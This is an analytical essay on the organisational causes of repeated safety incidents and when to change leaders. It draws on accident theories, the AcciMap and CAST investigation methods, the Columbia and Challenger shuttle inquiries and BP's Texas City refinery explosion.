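# Repeated safety incidents: organisational causes and the case for changing leaders

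## Incidents, causes and the theories behind them

Airlines, refineries, hospitals, railways and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence all run technology that can do serious harm when it fails. Some of these organisations go for years without trouble, while others have repeated safety incidents. Investigators then have to decide whether the incidents come from separate technical faults or from the way the organisation is managed. Boards, owners and regulators must also decide whether the people in charge should stay if management is at fault. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about what causes accidents, and they disagree sharply on how much any leader can do to prevent them.

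A hypothetical company stores solvents in large tanks beside a river. In March a level gauge sticks and a tank overflows. In September a hose coupling splits while a lorry is unloading. The following May a pump starts to leak, the emergency valve that should isolate it does not close, and eleven tonnes of solvent run into the river. The three incidents happen within fourteen months, and each involves a different broken part. The company could replace the gauge, the coupling and the valve within a week, but it has to decide whether those repairs are enough or whether it needs new management.

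### The terms

An incident is an unwanted event of any size that causes harm or breaks a safety limit, so the overflow in March counts even if it hurt nobody. The proximate cause is the last physical, software or human failure before the harm, such as the valve failure in May.

Suppose the maintenance log shows that all three parts had missed their inspections because the terminal manager had cut the inspection crew from six people to three to meet a cost target from head office. The small crew and the target behind it are the organisational cause. An organisational cause is a feature of the way managers run the organisation (its budget, deadlines, staffing, authority or reporting) that let the proximate cause arise or persist. The valve had been corroding since the autumn, but this did no harm for months because nobody needed to close it. The corrosion was a latent condition, a weakness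 present in the organisation long before an incident and harmless until it combines with other failures.

A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that shows the same weakness as a later serious one. If the valve had closed a few seconds late in a drill in January, the drill was a precursor of the spill in May. The incidents of March and September involved a gauge and a hose coupling, which have little in common with a valve, but all three parts had missed an inspection for the same reason. Those incidents count as precursors if the weakness is described as whatever caused the missed inspections, but not if it is described as a faulty valve. Much of the disagreement over repeated incidents is about which of these descriptions to use.

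Finally, safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other aims. At the terminal, it affects whether a shift supervisor carries out an inspection when it is due or postpones it because six lorries are waiting at the gate. It is the least precise of these terms, and with hindsight an investigator can find a poor safety culture behind almost any accident.

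### Weaknesses that managers could have found

An investigator's starting theory affects what they find. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* illustrates this with the domino model of the 1930s, which describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, most of which represent something about a person. An investigator using that model will probably conclude that an operator was careless.

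In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found common features, including rigid beliefs within institutions, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one, and neglect of complaints from outsiders. He developed the idea in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). *Barry Turner*, a later article on his work, quotes the stages of his account. At first, an organisation has accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During an "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate unnoticed, until a precipitating incident connects them and exposes the existing problems. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, describes the incubation period as a failure to handle information, in which people filter out warning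 signals or do not recognise them, so nobody acts and the problems grow.

Turner's approach puts a heavy responsibility on leaders, because they decide who hears about a slow valve or a neighbour's letter about the smell of solvent. But Turner's *Causes of disaster* (1994) separates disasters that come from errors and unprofessional conduct from those that arise from an organisation's normal functioning. Tighter managerial control is the remedy for errors and misconduct, but when normal functioning produces the disaster, the system itself may need a large-scale redesign.

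The best-known model in the field is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it as a series of barriers between a hazard and its victims, each with holes that open and close. Harm follows when the holes happen to line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* sets out Reason's two kinds of holes: active failures, which are the errors and violations of front-line workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed design. Reason wanted organisations to find and neutralise the latent failures before a local event triggered them.

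Incidents can become much more frequent when several barriers weaken together, even if no single barrier looks alarming. If three barriers protect the river and each fails independently on one occasion in a hundred, all three fail together once in a million occasions. If halving the inspection crew makes each barrier fail once in twenty, all three fail together once in 8,000 occasions, 125 times as often. The true figure may be worse, because this calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers launched it in cold weather partly because a second O-ring seal backed up the first, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail.

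Reason's model does not imply that leaders are to blame for every accident. He held that people make errors even in the best-run organisations, and the holes in an organisation's defences can line up by bad luck. A single incident is therefore weak evidence of poor management, and the evidence is much stronger when several incidents share an underlying weakness.

### Systems that fail under any management

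The American sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) that in some systems a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever anyone does to increase safety. Such systems have interactive complexity, which means their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. They also have tight coupling, which means a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving no time to stop and think.

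SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, an overview of accident theories from a Norwegian research institute, explains why Perrow thought even good managers could not cope with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A complex system produces surprises that no rulebook covers, so the staff on the spot need the freedom to respond as they judge best. A tightly coupled system needs a fast, coordinated response, so authority has to be centralised and staff have to follow drills. An organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised, so no way of organising works for a system that needs both. Adding safeguards may also make matters worse, since each one adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that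 engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

On this theory, a new chief executive inherits the same plant and the same dilemma. Leaders can simplify the system or loosen its couplings. Perrow thought society should give up a technology if leaders can do neither and a catastrophe is possible. He recommended this for large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons.

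The record does not fit Perrow's theory very well. Leveson and colleagues point out that he classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years and commercial aircraft crash very rarely. He put manufacturing and mining in safer categories, but refineries, chemical plants and mines have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he may have inferred the complexity of some systems from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. His critics accept what he wrote about redundancy but note that engineers have other ways to make a system safer, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, and that these often make the system simpler.

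Perrow himself also limited his theory to system accidents, in which several failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. He distinguished these from component failure accidents, in which one or two parts fail and the consequences are predictable. SINTEF applies the distinction to the train collision at Åsta in Norway, which was hardly a system accident. A single error was enough to cause it, on a single-track line without automatic train control. A similar collision had happened at Tretten in 1975, and several people had warned of another. The same reasoning applies to the solvent terminal. Anyone could have predicted what a leaking pump and a stuck valve would do, so its managers cannot use Perrow's theory as an excuse.

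### Organisations with long safe records

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to run dangerous operations safely, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the work and that Karl Weick soon joined them. Weick and his co-authors later named five habits of these "high-reliability organisations": their people worry constantly about what could fail, distrust simple explanations, watch day-to-day operations closely, prepare to recover from the errors that get through, and let whoever has the most relevant experience decide.

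This theory places the most responsibility on leaders, since executives can encourage such habits or let them lapse. *High reliability organizations* (2019) links the third habit to distant executives and cites Boeing's decision to move its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers and factories in Seattle.

Dulac and colleagues are unconvinced, and they seem right on several points. Roberts had counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They reply that it is hard to think of an organisation with low reliability by that standard, and that the accident rate in carrier landings is in fact relatively high. They also deny that the Berkeley cases refute Perrow's argument. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which is loose coupling.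 A carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather with few consequences. A company that makes its money unloading lorries has a conflict of aims that the carrier's crew did not have. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations for their good records and described their habits without a comparison group of organisations with bad records, so nobody can tell which habits made the difference.

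### Drift towards the limit

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997), who worked on industrial risk at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, described how a safe organisation can become unsafe without anybody deciding that it should. He pictured everyday work as movement within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload is more than staff will accept beyond the second, and staff lose control of the hazard beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, staff save effort to avoid overload, and both move the work towards the third boundary. People constantly vary how they do a job, and under these pressures they tend to settle on the cheaper and easier variations.

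Layers of defence, which Reason relied on, make the drift hard to notice. If several defences back each other up, a breach of one has no visible effect, so the defences decay while pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates. Sociologists use the term "normalisation of deviance" for cases where people come to accept a departure from the rules because earlier ones did no harm. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and ship operations had each economised within their own departments, and none of them could see how much of the overall safety margin was gone. He argued that if such a company prevents one "root cause", another will very likely release the accident at some other time. If he is right, the terminal's three repairs will do very little to prevent further incidents.

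The implications for its leaders are less clear. They control part of the pressure, since head office chose the cost target. But their successors would face the same competition, and Rasmussen's analysis of shipping accidents extended beyond shipowners to legislators and the bodies that certify ships. He thought a safety culture campaign works only as long as someone keeps it up. On this account, a new chief executive who launched one but left the cost target unchanged would do little more than delay further incidents.

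Rasmussen's evidence came largely from organisations that had already had an accident, so it cannot show how many others drift and then recover. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. Because the simulation starts from his assumptions, it shows that they are consistent with one another but not that companies behave this way.

### What would favour one theory over another

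Individual accidents rarely settle which theory is right. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or the long decline in crashes proves the Berkeley group right. They find the same ambiguity in Scott Sagan's collection of near misses with nuclear weapons, where a reader can attribute the outcome to luck or to robust defences.

Accident rates are better evidence, but only if they cover the same activity over the same period, as Dulac and colleagues require. If incidents follow from the technology, twenty companies running terminals with the same tanks and solvents should have rates that differ by little more than chance. The technology could not explain a rate that stayed far above the others year after year. However, three incidents are a small number, and a single bad year would not prove that a company differs from the rest.

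One organisation's records can also help distinguish between the theories. A written warning, such as a note on the January drill, supports Turner and Reason and counts against Perrow, whose system accidents surprise even people who know the plant well. A combination of failures that no competent engineer could have listed beforehand supports Perrow. If there was drift, as Rasmussen's theory holds, the records should show inspections getting later and margins thinner as targets tightened. A flaw present when the plant opened fits Reason's theory but not Rasmussen's. Recurrence after a repair is also informative, and is one of five tests for whether a list of deficiencies points to management. The other four are knowledge and delay, a shared management cause, discovery by outsiders, and comparison with peers.

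### Which leaders

The three missed inspections at the terminal do point to management, but "management" is too vague to determine who should go. A leadership change can mean replacing the chief executive, the board, or the executive responsible for safety. The chief executive usually sets budgets and deadlines. The board appoints the chief executive and decides which results to reward. The safety executive oversees inspections and reporting, and in some companies can order work to stop.

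If the terminal company's safety executive had asked in writing for the full crew of six and the chief executive had refused, dismissing the safety executive would remove the one senior person who had seen the problem. If the safety executive had kept the drill result from the chief executive, dismissal would be easier to justify, although the Berkeley researchers would still want to know why the chief executive never asked. If the board had tied the chief executive's bonus to the cost target, a successor on the same terms would have the same reason to keep the crew at three.

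## How investigators trace a technical failure to management

Before anyone can hold the solvent terminal's leaders responsible for the spill, an investigator has to trace the corroded valve to a management decision and prove every link between them. Otherwise, managers can attribute the failure to ordinary corrosion. Many investigations never establish that connection. According to *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), guidance from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, international regulators doubt that organisations learn enough from incidents and want more rigorous analyses that reach the underlying causes.

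### From the broken part to the decision

Before they argue about causes, investigators build a timeline of who did what and when, using logs, emails, instrument readings and wreckage. A good timeline also shows when each person learned each fact. If a terminal manager received the result of a January drill in June, after a spill, he could not have used it to prevent the spill.

Investigators then list the barriers that should have stopped the hazard and find out which ones failed. At the terminal, these barriers include the inspection and the emergency valve. For each failed barrier, investigators ask who had the authority to strengthen it and what that person knew at the time. These questions usually lead them to management, because the technician who missed the inspection did not decide how many technicians to employ.

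Finally, investigators ask what shaped the decision: the budget, the deadline, the rules, earlier decisions, and what the organisation rewarded. The safety researcher Dekker (2017) treats human error as the starting point of an investigation, whether the error was a manager's or an operator's. He considers "poor management" as weak a conclusion as "careless operator" because neither explains why a competent person did what they did.

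This last question has no natural end, so an investigator needs a rule for when to stop asking it. Head office set the terminal's cost target because margins were thin, and margins were thin because of competition.

### AcciMap and CAST

Two widely used methods imply such a rule. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of accident research, lists both among the four "systems thinking" methods researchers have used most since 2000.

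Rasmussen, who also described the drift towards the limit, developed AcciMap. The analyst draws a chart with a row for each level of control: government at the top, then regulators, company management, supervisors, the work itself, and the equipment at the bottom. Each decision or event goes in its row, and arrows connect it to whatever it affected below. The terminal's corroded valve would sit near the bottom, with arrows leading down to it from the missed inspection, the smaller crew and the cost target. The analyst examines every level instead of stopping at the first error or the first cause that is easy to fix, and the chart ends with conditions that nobody on it could have changed.

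The engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP). STAMP is an accident model that treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat can keep a room from freezing only if it gets a correct reading and can switch on the heating. Similarly, a manager can control an inspection programme only with correct information and the means to act on it. The analyst therefore draws the whole control structure, in which a controller may be a person, an office or a device. For each controller, the analyst records its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, what information it had, and what the people involved believed about the state of the plant. The analyst can stop after explaining why each controller's action seemed reasonable at the time and why nothing elsewhere in the structure corrected it.

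AcciMap would lead an investigator upwards from the terminal, perhaps to a regulator that accepted its inspection plan without a visit. CAST would lead to missing feedback, such as the chief executive receiving no report of how many inspections were overdue. Neither method identifies a single root cause or a person to dismiss.

### The foam that struck Columbia

The inquiry into the loss of the American space shuttle Columbia illustrates these steps. Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 on mission STS-107. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and broke through the heat-resistant front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The shuttle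 broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, and all seven crew members died. The Board's 13 members spent nearly seven months on the inquiry, with a staff of more than 120 and some 400 NASA engineers, and held more than 200 formal interviews.

To protect the heat shield, the shuttle's designers relied mainly on a requirement that the tank shed no debris. They expected this to work, so they built the shield to withstand only the most trivial impacts. The tank shed debris on the first flight, in 1981, after which NASA replaced more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographs of foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had images.

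The remaining barrier was procedural. If NASA classed a problem as an "In-Flight Anomaly", engineers had to resolve it, or show that it did not threaten the shuttle or its crew, before the next launch. The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where struts attach the tank to the orbiter. The Board examined every known foam loss from that ramp and how NASA had classified each one.

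| Mission | Foam lost from the ramp area | What NASA did about it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly; closed after repairs to the orbiter's tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Several pieces, the largest 28 inches across | Anomaly; closed after engineers made vent holes in the foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two anomalies; one office closed its own as an "accepted flight risk", the other as no safety issue |
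| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nothing; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nothing; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action", a lower class; answer due after the next launch |
| STS-107, January 2003 | About 20 by 10 by 6 inches | Anomaly, after the accident |

In 1983 NASA repaired the damage but did not fix the cause. In 1992 two offices closed the same event for contradictory reasons: one accepted it as a risk, and the other said it posed none. The decision of October 2002 was the most serious. NASA's photographic experts recommended classifying that month's event as an anomaly, but a board under the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, gave it a less serious classification. The board asked for an explanation by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, and then let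 the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight.

Managers reviewed the foam losses again on 31 October. The manager responsible for the tank told them that foam had never endangered a flight and, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the foam would stay on, which implied a 1 per cent risk of loss per flight. NASA knew by then of four losses in about 110 flights, a rate of nearly 4 per cent. The Board counted only the 72 missions with good enough images, added two losses that nobody had noticed, and arrived at about 10 per cent. Over the ten flights NASA planned for the following 16 months, the chance of losing ramp foam at least once was roughly one in ten at the safety office's rate and about two in three at the Board's.

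### Three requests for images

NASA's photographic experts saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale for pictures of the wing in orbit, which would have to come from the military. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the main contractor, passed on a similar request from the engineers analysing the strike. The same day Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired that group, emailed his own department to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

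The engineers needed pictures because they could not determine the damage from calculations alone. Earlier engineers had calibrated their computer model, Crater, on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured roughly 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because the model had overestimated the damage from small pieces, but they knew that the damage depended on where the foam had struck.

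By the morning of 22 January, Hale and another manager, Lambert Austin, had contacted the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers analysing the strike, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes from the time, she said that nobody could do anything about damage even if the pictures showed it.

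The emails from those days are the best evidence of what she knew. On 21 January she wrote about the October argument for flying with foam loss: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". About an hour after the cancellation, she asked whether foam was too light to ever endanger the orbiter. Austin answered "NO" that afternoon and explained that foam damage could lead to structural failure during re-entry, but nobody revived the cancelled request.

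Ham's other duties help explain this. She was also due to manage launch integration for the next mission, and NASA's rules would delay that launch if the October argument was unsound. The Board concluded that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next flight. Whoever gave her both jobs made her responsible for the safety of the mission in orbit while giving her a reason to want the next one to launch on time.

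### The launch date

NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. Its station programme was late and over budget, and the agency feared losing the support of the White House and Congress. Shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's head every month, and typically more than half of their slides were about how many spare days remained in the schedule for Node 2. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date. By December 2002 the managers had used up all the spare days and expected to be one or two months late, but they kept the target date.

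Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but staff disagreed, and the Board believed the staff. It was more careful about the effect on the foam decisions, writing only that the launch date "may well have subtly influenced" them. This caution was justified, because the Board had documents for each step in the classification of the foam but cited none in which a manager weighed the foam problem against the launch date. The case that schedule pressure played a part is weaker because it rests on timing and interviews.

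### As much weight as the foam

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It traced the organisational causes to the compromises that got the shuttle approved, later years of tight budgets and shifting priorities, and a habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. It also told the White House and Congress to accept their share of responsibility, so an AcciMap of the accident would include causes in its top row, which covers government.

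The Board cleared some lower-level workers whom a narrower inquiry might have blamed. It found no sign that they had been negligent in applying the foam, according to the list of findings published by Spaceflight Now.

Nobody can measure what share of the accident was organisational, but the Board's judgement that the organisation contributed "as much" as the tank determined what it recommended. It wanted changes in the organisation as well as in the tank because it thought that repairs alone would do little to prevent another accident.

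### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

NASA had already lost one shuttle, Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch in January 1986 because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on the inquiries into both accidents, remarked on "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already attributed the earlier accident to the "normalisation of deviance". This begins when engineers find something the design does not allow, such as hot gas eroding an O-ring, conclude after studying it that the shuttle can tolerate that much damage, and recommend flying. Their decision sets a precedent. The next case of erosion no longer surprises them because it falls within their experience, and a slightly worse case extends that experience. They come to take each safe landing as evidence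 that the flaw is harmless. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking a crew's lives. Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same course of events in the Challenger and Columbia accidents. After a shuttle launch in January 1985 that followed three exceptionally cold nights, engineers discovered that gas had burned past the first O-ring in a booster joint and reached the second. They decided that such cold was unlikely to return and put off the tests that would have shown its effect. NASA had once given the joint its highest danger rating, but it later lowered the rating, and in the month before the Challenger accident it removed the joint from its list of open problems.

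The day before the launch, with more cold weather forecast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended a delay. Thirty-four people discussed the recommendation by telephone for two and a half hours. NASA's booster manager objected to it, the company's managers voted without their engineers, and the company withdrew it. In both 1986 and 2003, managers in effect asked engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

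Before Challenger, the booster engineers had written increasingly worried memos about O-ring damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for similar memos about foam and found none, which suggests that by 2003 NASA had accepted foam loss more fully than it had ever accepted O-ring damage.

### Whether new people would have been enough

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held individuals accountable for their actions, but wrote that NASA could not solve its problems "simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". It rejected the usual response to an accident, in which an organisation repairs the part and replaces the person closest to the failure.

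Its evidence came from the 17 years between the accidents, during which NASA had different heads and the country had different presidents and Congresses. After Challenger, NASA set up a new headquarters safety office, as the official inquiry had asked, but safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were meant to check. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. Budget cuts and outsourcing later undid many of the other reforms. In 1999, an expert team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk.

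A new leader can even add to the pressure. Sean O'Keefe took over NASA shortly before these events with a mandate to bring the station's costs and schedule under control, and staff associated the Node 2 date with him.

This is good evidence that changing leaders is not enough when funding and lines of authority stay the same, but it is not evidence that NASA should have kept the same people. The Board also had no comparison, such as a similar agency that replaced its leaders and reformed its structure at the same time.

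### Hindsight and the investigator's method

Everyone on the Board knew how the flight had ended. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, and this hindsight bias makes earlier decisions look worse. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, compared launching with known faults to Russian roulette. The Board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, because NASA's managers did not think the gun was loaded. They were getting mixed signals, since one flight with damage was followed by several without. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study safety management, discuss hindsight bias together with attribution error, the habit of attributing what people do to their character when their circumstances explain it better. Both errors make it too easy to conclude that a manager should be removed.

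Another objection is that an investigation's method can influence which causes it finds. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals and the theory of accidents behind each. All eight were based on the assumption that causes run in chains, though complicated ones, and the paper concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its manual. The Swedish nuclear industry, for example, used a method that requires equal attention to people, technology and organisation, according to *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a review for the country's nuclear regulator. Investigators using such a method will probably find organisational causes in every investigation because they are required to look for them.

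The 2009 study compared manuals, not the conclusions of several teams investigating the same accident, so it shows how a method can influence an inquiry but not by how much.

The same objection applies to Columbia. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the Board compares the two accidents, so she helped to decide that her own theory of normalised deviance fitted again. NASA's own staff made the classifications in the table, all but the last before the accident, so these do not depend on her interpretation, but the claim that both accidents had the same organisational cause depends on it much more.

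### Checks on both problems

Investigators can best guard against hindsight by judging each decision only by what the person knew, or could easily have found out, on that day. Nobody in 2002 knew about the foam losses of October 1992 and 1994, so those losses show a fault in NASA's review of its films, not in the decisions of the managers who met in October 2002. The 99 per cent estimate fails even by this stricter standard, because four losses were already on file. The cancellation of the images also fails, because even without knowing that the wing had a hole in it, one could see that the engineers lacked information and had asked for it.

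Investigators can also test each supposed cause by asking whether the outcome would probably have changed without it. The Board suggested that if managers had classed the foam loss of October 2002 as an anomaly, they might have taken the next strike more seriously or not flown Columbia at all. That is possible, but NASA had closed earlier anomalies with tile repairs and vent holes, and had kept one open through nine flights, so a stricter label might only have added paperwork. The Node 2 launch date cannot fully explain the accident either, because NASA was accepting foam loss in 1983, long before anyone had planned Node 2. At most, the date made it harder for NASA to stop accepting foam loss.

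The missing images of Columbia are a stronger case for tracing the failure to management. On a flight in 1988, Mission Control learned of a debris strike and had the crew inspect the heat shield with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm in 2003, but the earlier flight shows that NASA could respond to a strike by looking for damage. Pictures would have saved Columbia's crew only if they had shown the hole and a rescue had been feasible. The Board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have succeeded, so it could claim at most that the crew had lost a chance of survival.

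An investigator's method can influence the findings. One safeguard is to look for evidence that would disprove the favoured explanation. Five of the seven losses of ramp foam had happened on Columbia itself, and Board members at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious trend. They then found that Columbia had carried the right cameras for longer than most other shuttles. It had flown 28 of the 113 missions, but 26 of the roughly 70 with usable images. If all the shuttles lost foam equally often, the chance of five or more of the seven losses happening on Columbia would be about 1 in 100 based on all missions flown, and about 1 in 20 based on missions with images. The cameras explain much of the pattern, though perhaps not all of it, and the Board dropped the accusation. Using a second team with a different method is another useful but expensive check.

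Investigators can also ask whether someone other than Ham, with the same information and the same two jobs, would have acted differently as chair of the Mission Management Team in January 2003. Different managers had made a similar mistake in 1986, which suggests that many people would have done as Ham did. But Hale and Austin, who were managers in the same programme and faced the same launch date, had both tried to get the pictures, so another chair might well have let the request go ahead. Even then, the shuttle would still have flown with a tank that shed foam, under an October ruling that this was safe.

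## When a list of known deficiencies points to management

NASA's shuttle managers argued for twenty years over one fault, but organisations with repeated incidents more often have dozens or hundreds. Suppose the solvent terminal's safety executive orders a full inspection after the May spill, and the inspectors list 120 problems, from a corroded bolt to a missing drawing. Each is a known deficiency, meaning a safety weakness that someone in the organisation has recorded and nobody has yet corrected. The list could be the first honest account of the terminal's condition in years. That would be a reason to keep the executive who ordered the inspection, though a newspaper that obtained the list would probably treat it as proof of bad management.

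### What a long list can mean

The length of a list of known deficiencies depends on how many faults there are and how many of them people report. Suppose one terminal has 200 faults a year and its staff report 90% of them, while another has 400 and its staff report 20%. The better terminal would have 180 entries on its list and the worse one 80. A board that dismissed managers for long lists would punish the better terminal and give other managers a reason to keep their lists short.

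Serious harm provides a check on incident reports, because a death or a large fire is harder to leave out of the log than a near miss. If reports increase while serious harm stays level or falls, people are probably reporting more of what happens. If both increase, the site is probably getting more dangerous. The check can take years, since serious accidents are rare and even a badly run site can be lucky for that long.

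The speed at which items leave the list is often a more useful measure than the number on it. An item should leave after a corrective action, which is a change made to remove the deficiency. Each action should have an owner, a deadline and a check that it worked. Suppose the terminal has 120 open items and closes 10 a month. If it takes them in order, an item added today waits about 12 months. If 12 new items arrive each month, after a year the list has grown by 24 and a new item waits more than 14 months. A site with 300 open items that closes 100 a month has a longer list, but its items wait no more than about three months.

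### Five tests

The following five tests combine questions that recur in accident investigation reports. They are not an established scale, and there is no agreed number that an organisation has to fail before its deficiencies point to management.

1. Did the fault recur after someone declared it fixed?
2. Who with the power to act knew about it, and for how long?
3. Do different faults share a management cause, such as a budget cut or a deadline?
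4. Did outsiders find the fault before the organisation did?
5. Is the record worse than that of comparable organisations?

Recurring faults and known deficiencies overlap as signs of a management problem, since a fault that keeps coming back is usually one that somebody knew about. Identifying either one also takes detailed internal records, which outsiders rarely see unless there has been a disaster.

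### The explosion at Texas City

One such disaster happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, on 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol, and for more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without letting any out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), explains why they did not notice how full it was. The tower's level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and the sight glass was too dirty to read.

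The liquid flowed over the top into a pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves. For six minutes it poured into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The drum was too small, and its stack was open to the air instead of leading to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

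The Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews. It modelled its investigation on the Columbia inquiry, so it was always likely to find organisational causes. For that reason, BP's own audits, emails and budgets, which the Board quotes at length, are more persuasive than the Board's conclusions.

At its urging, BP also commissioned a panel to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Nancy Leveson, who developed the CAST method, was a member. Under its charter, the panel was not to apportion blame or repeat the search for the causes of the explosion.

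### A falling injury rate

Before the explosion, BP's managers thought safety at Texas City was improving, and the site's injury rate supported this view. In July 2004 the site reported its lowest ever rate of recordable injuries, measured per 100 full-time workers a year. This rate mostly reflects slips, falls and similar accidents. BP counted each death as one injury, so three deaths in a workforce of 1,800 would raise the rate by only 0.17. Explosions have different causes, and engineers call the work of preventing them process safety. It depends on sound equipment, working alarms and trained operators.

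Staff at Texas City submitted 48,000 safety observations in 2004 under a programme that asked them to watch each other work. The observations typically left out process safety, safety systems and anything managers did, so this long list largely missed the hazard most likely to kill many people at once.

Reports of that hazard were much scarcer. The Chemical Safety Board found eight serious releases from the unit's blowdown system between 1994 and 2004, three of which were not in any BP database. Different chapters of its report give different figures for how many of the eight BP investigated, ranging from none to three. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The Baker Panel thought that BP's system probably led to underreporting across its American refineries.

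The number of times the refinery lost containment of a substance did rise sharply, from 399 a year in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Better reporting might explain part of this increase, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because in 2004 the site also had a $30 million fire and three deaths, compared with an average of less than one death a year over the previous three decades.

### Faults that came back

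In February 1994 another distillation tower in the same unit overfilled. A faulty level reading misled the operators, relief valves opened, and a large amount of vapour came out of the same blowdown system. The refinery, then owned by Amoco, investigated this one. But engineers who reviewed the unit's hazards in 1998, and again in 2003 after BP had taken over, did not identify an overfilled tower as a way the drum could flood.

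A 1993 review also asked for a check on whether the unit's relief valves were the right size, but nobody did it. The following March an engineer wrongly concluded that a contractor had examined all the pipework, and the item was closed on that basis. In 2002 another team discovered that the study had not been done and that budget cuts had postponed it until the end of 2004. A further review in 2003 set a new deadline of 31 March 2005, which turned out to be eight days after the explosion.

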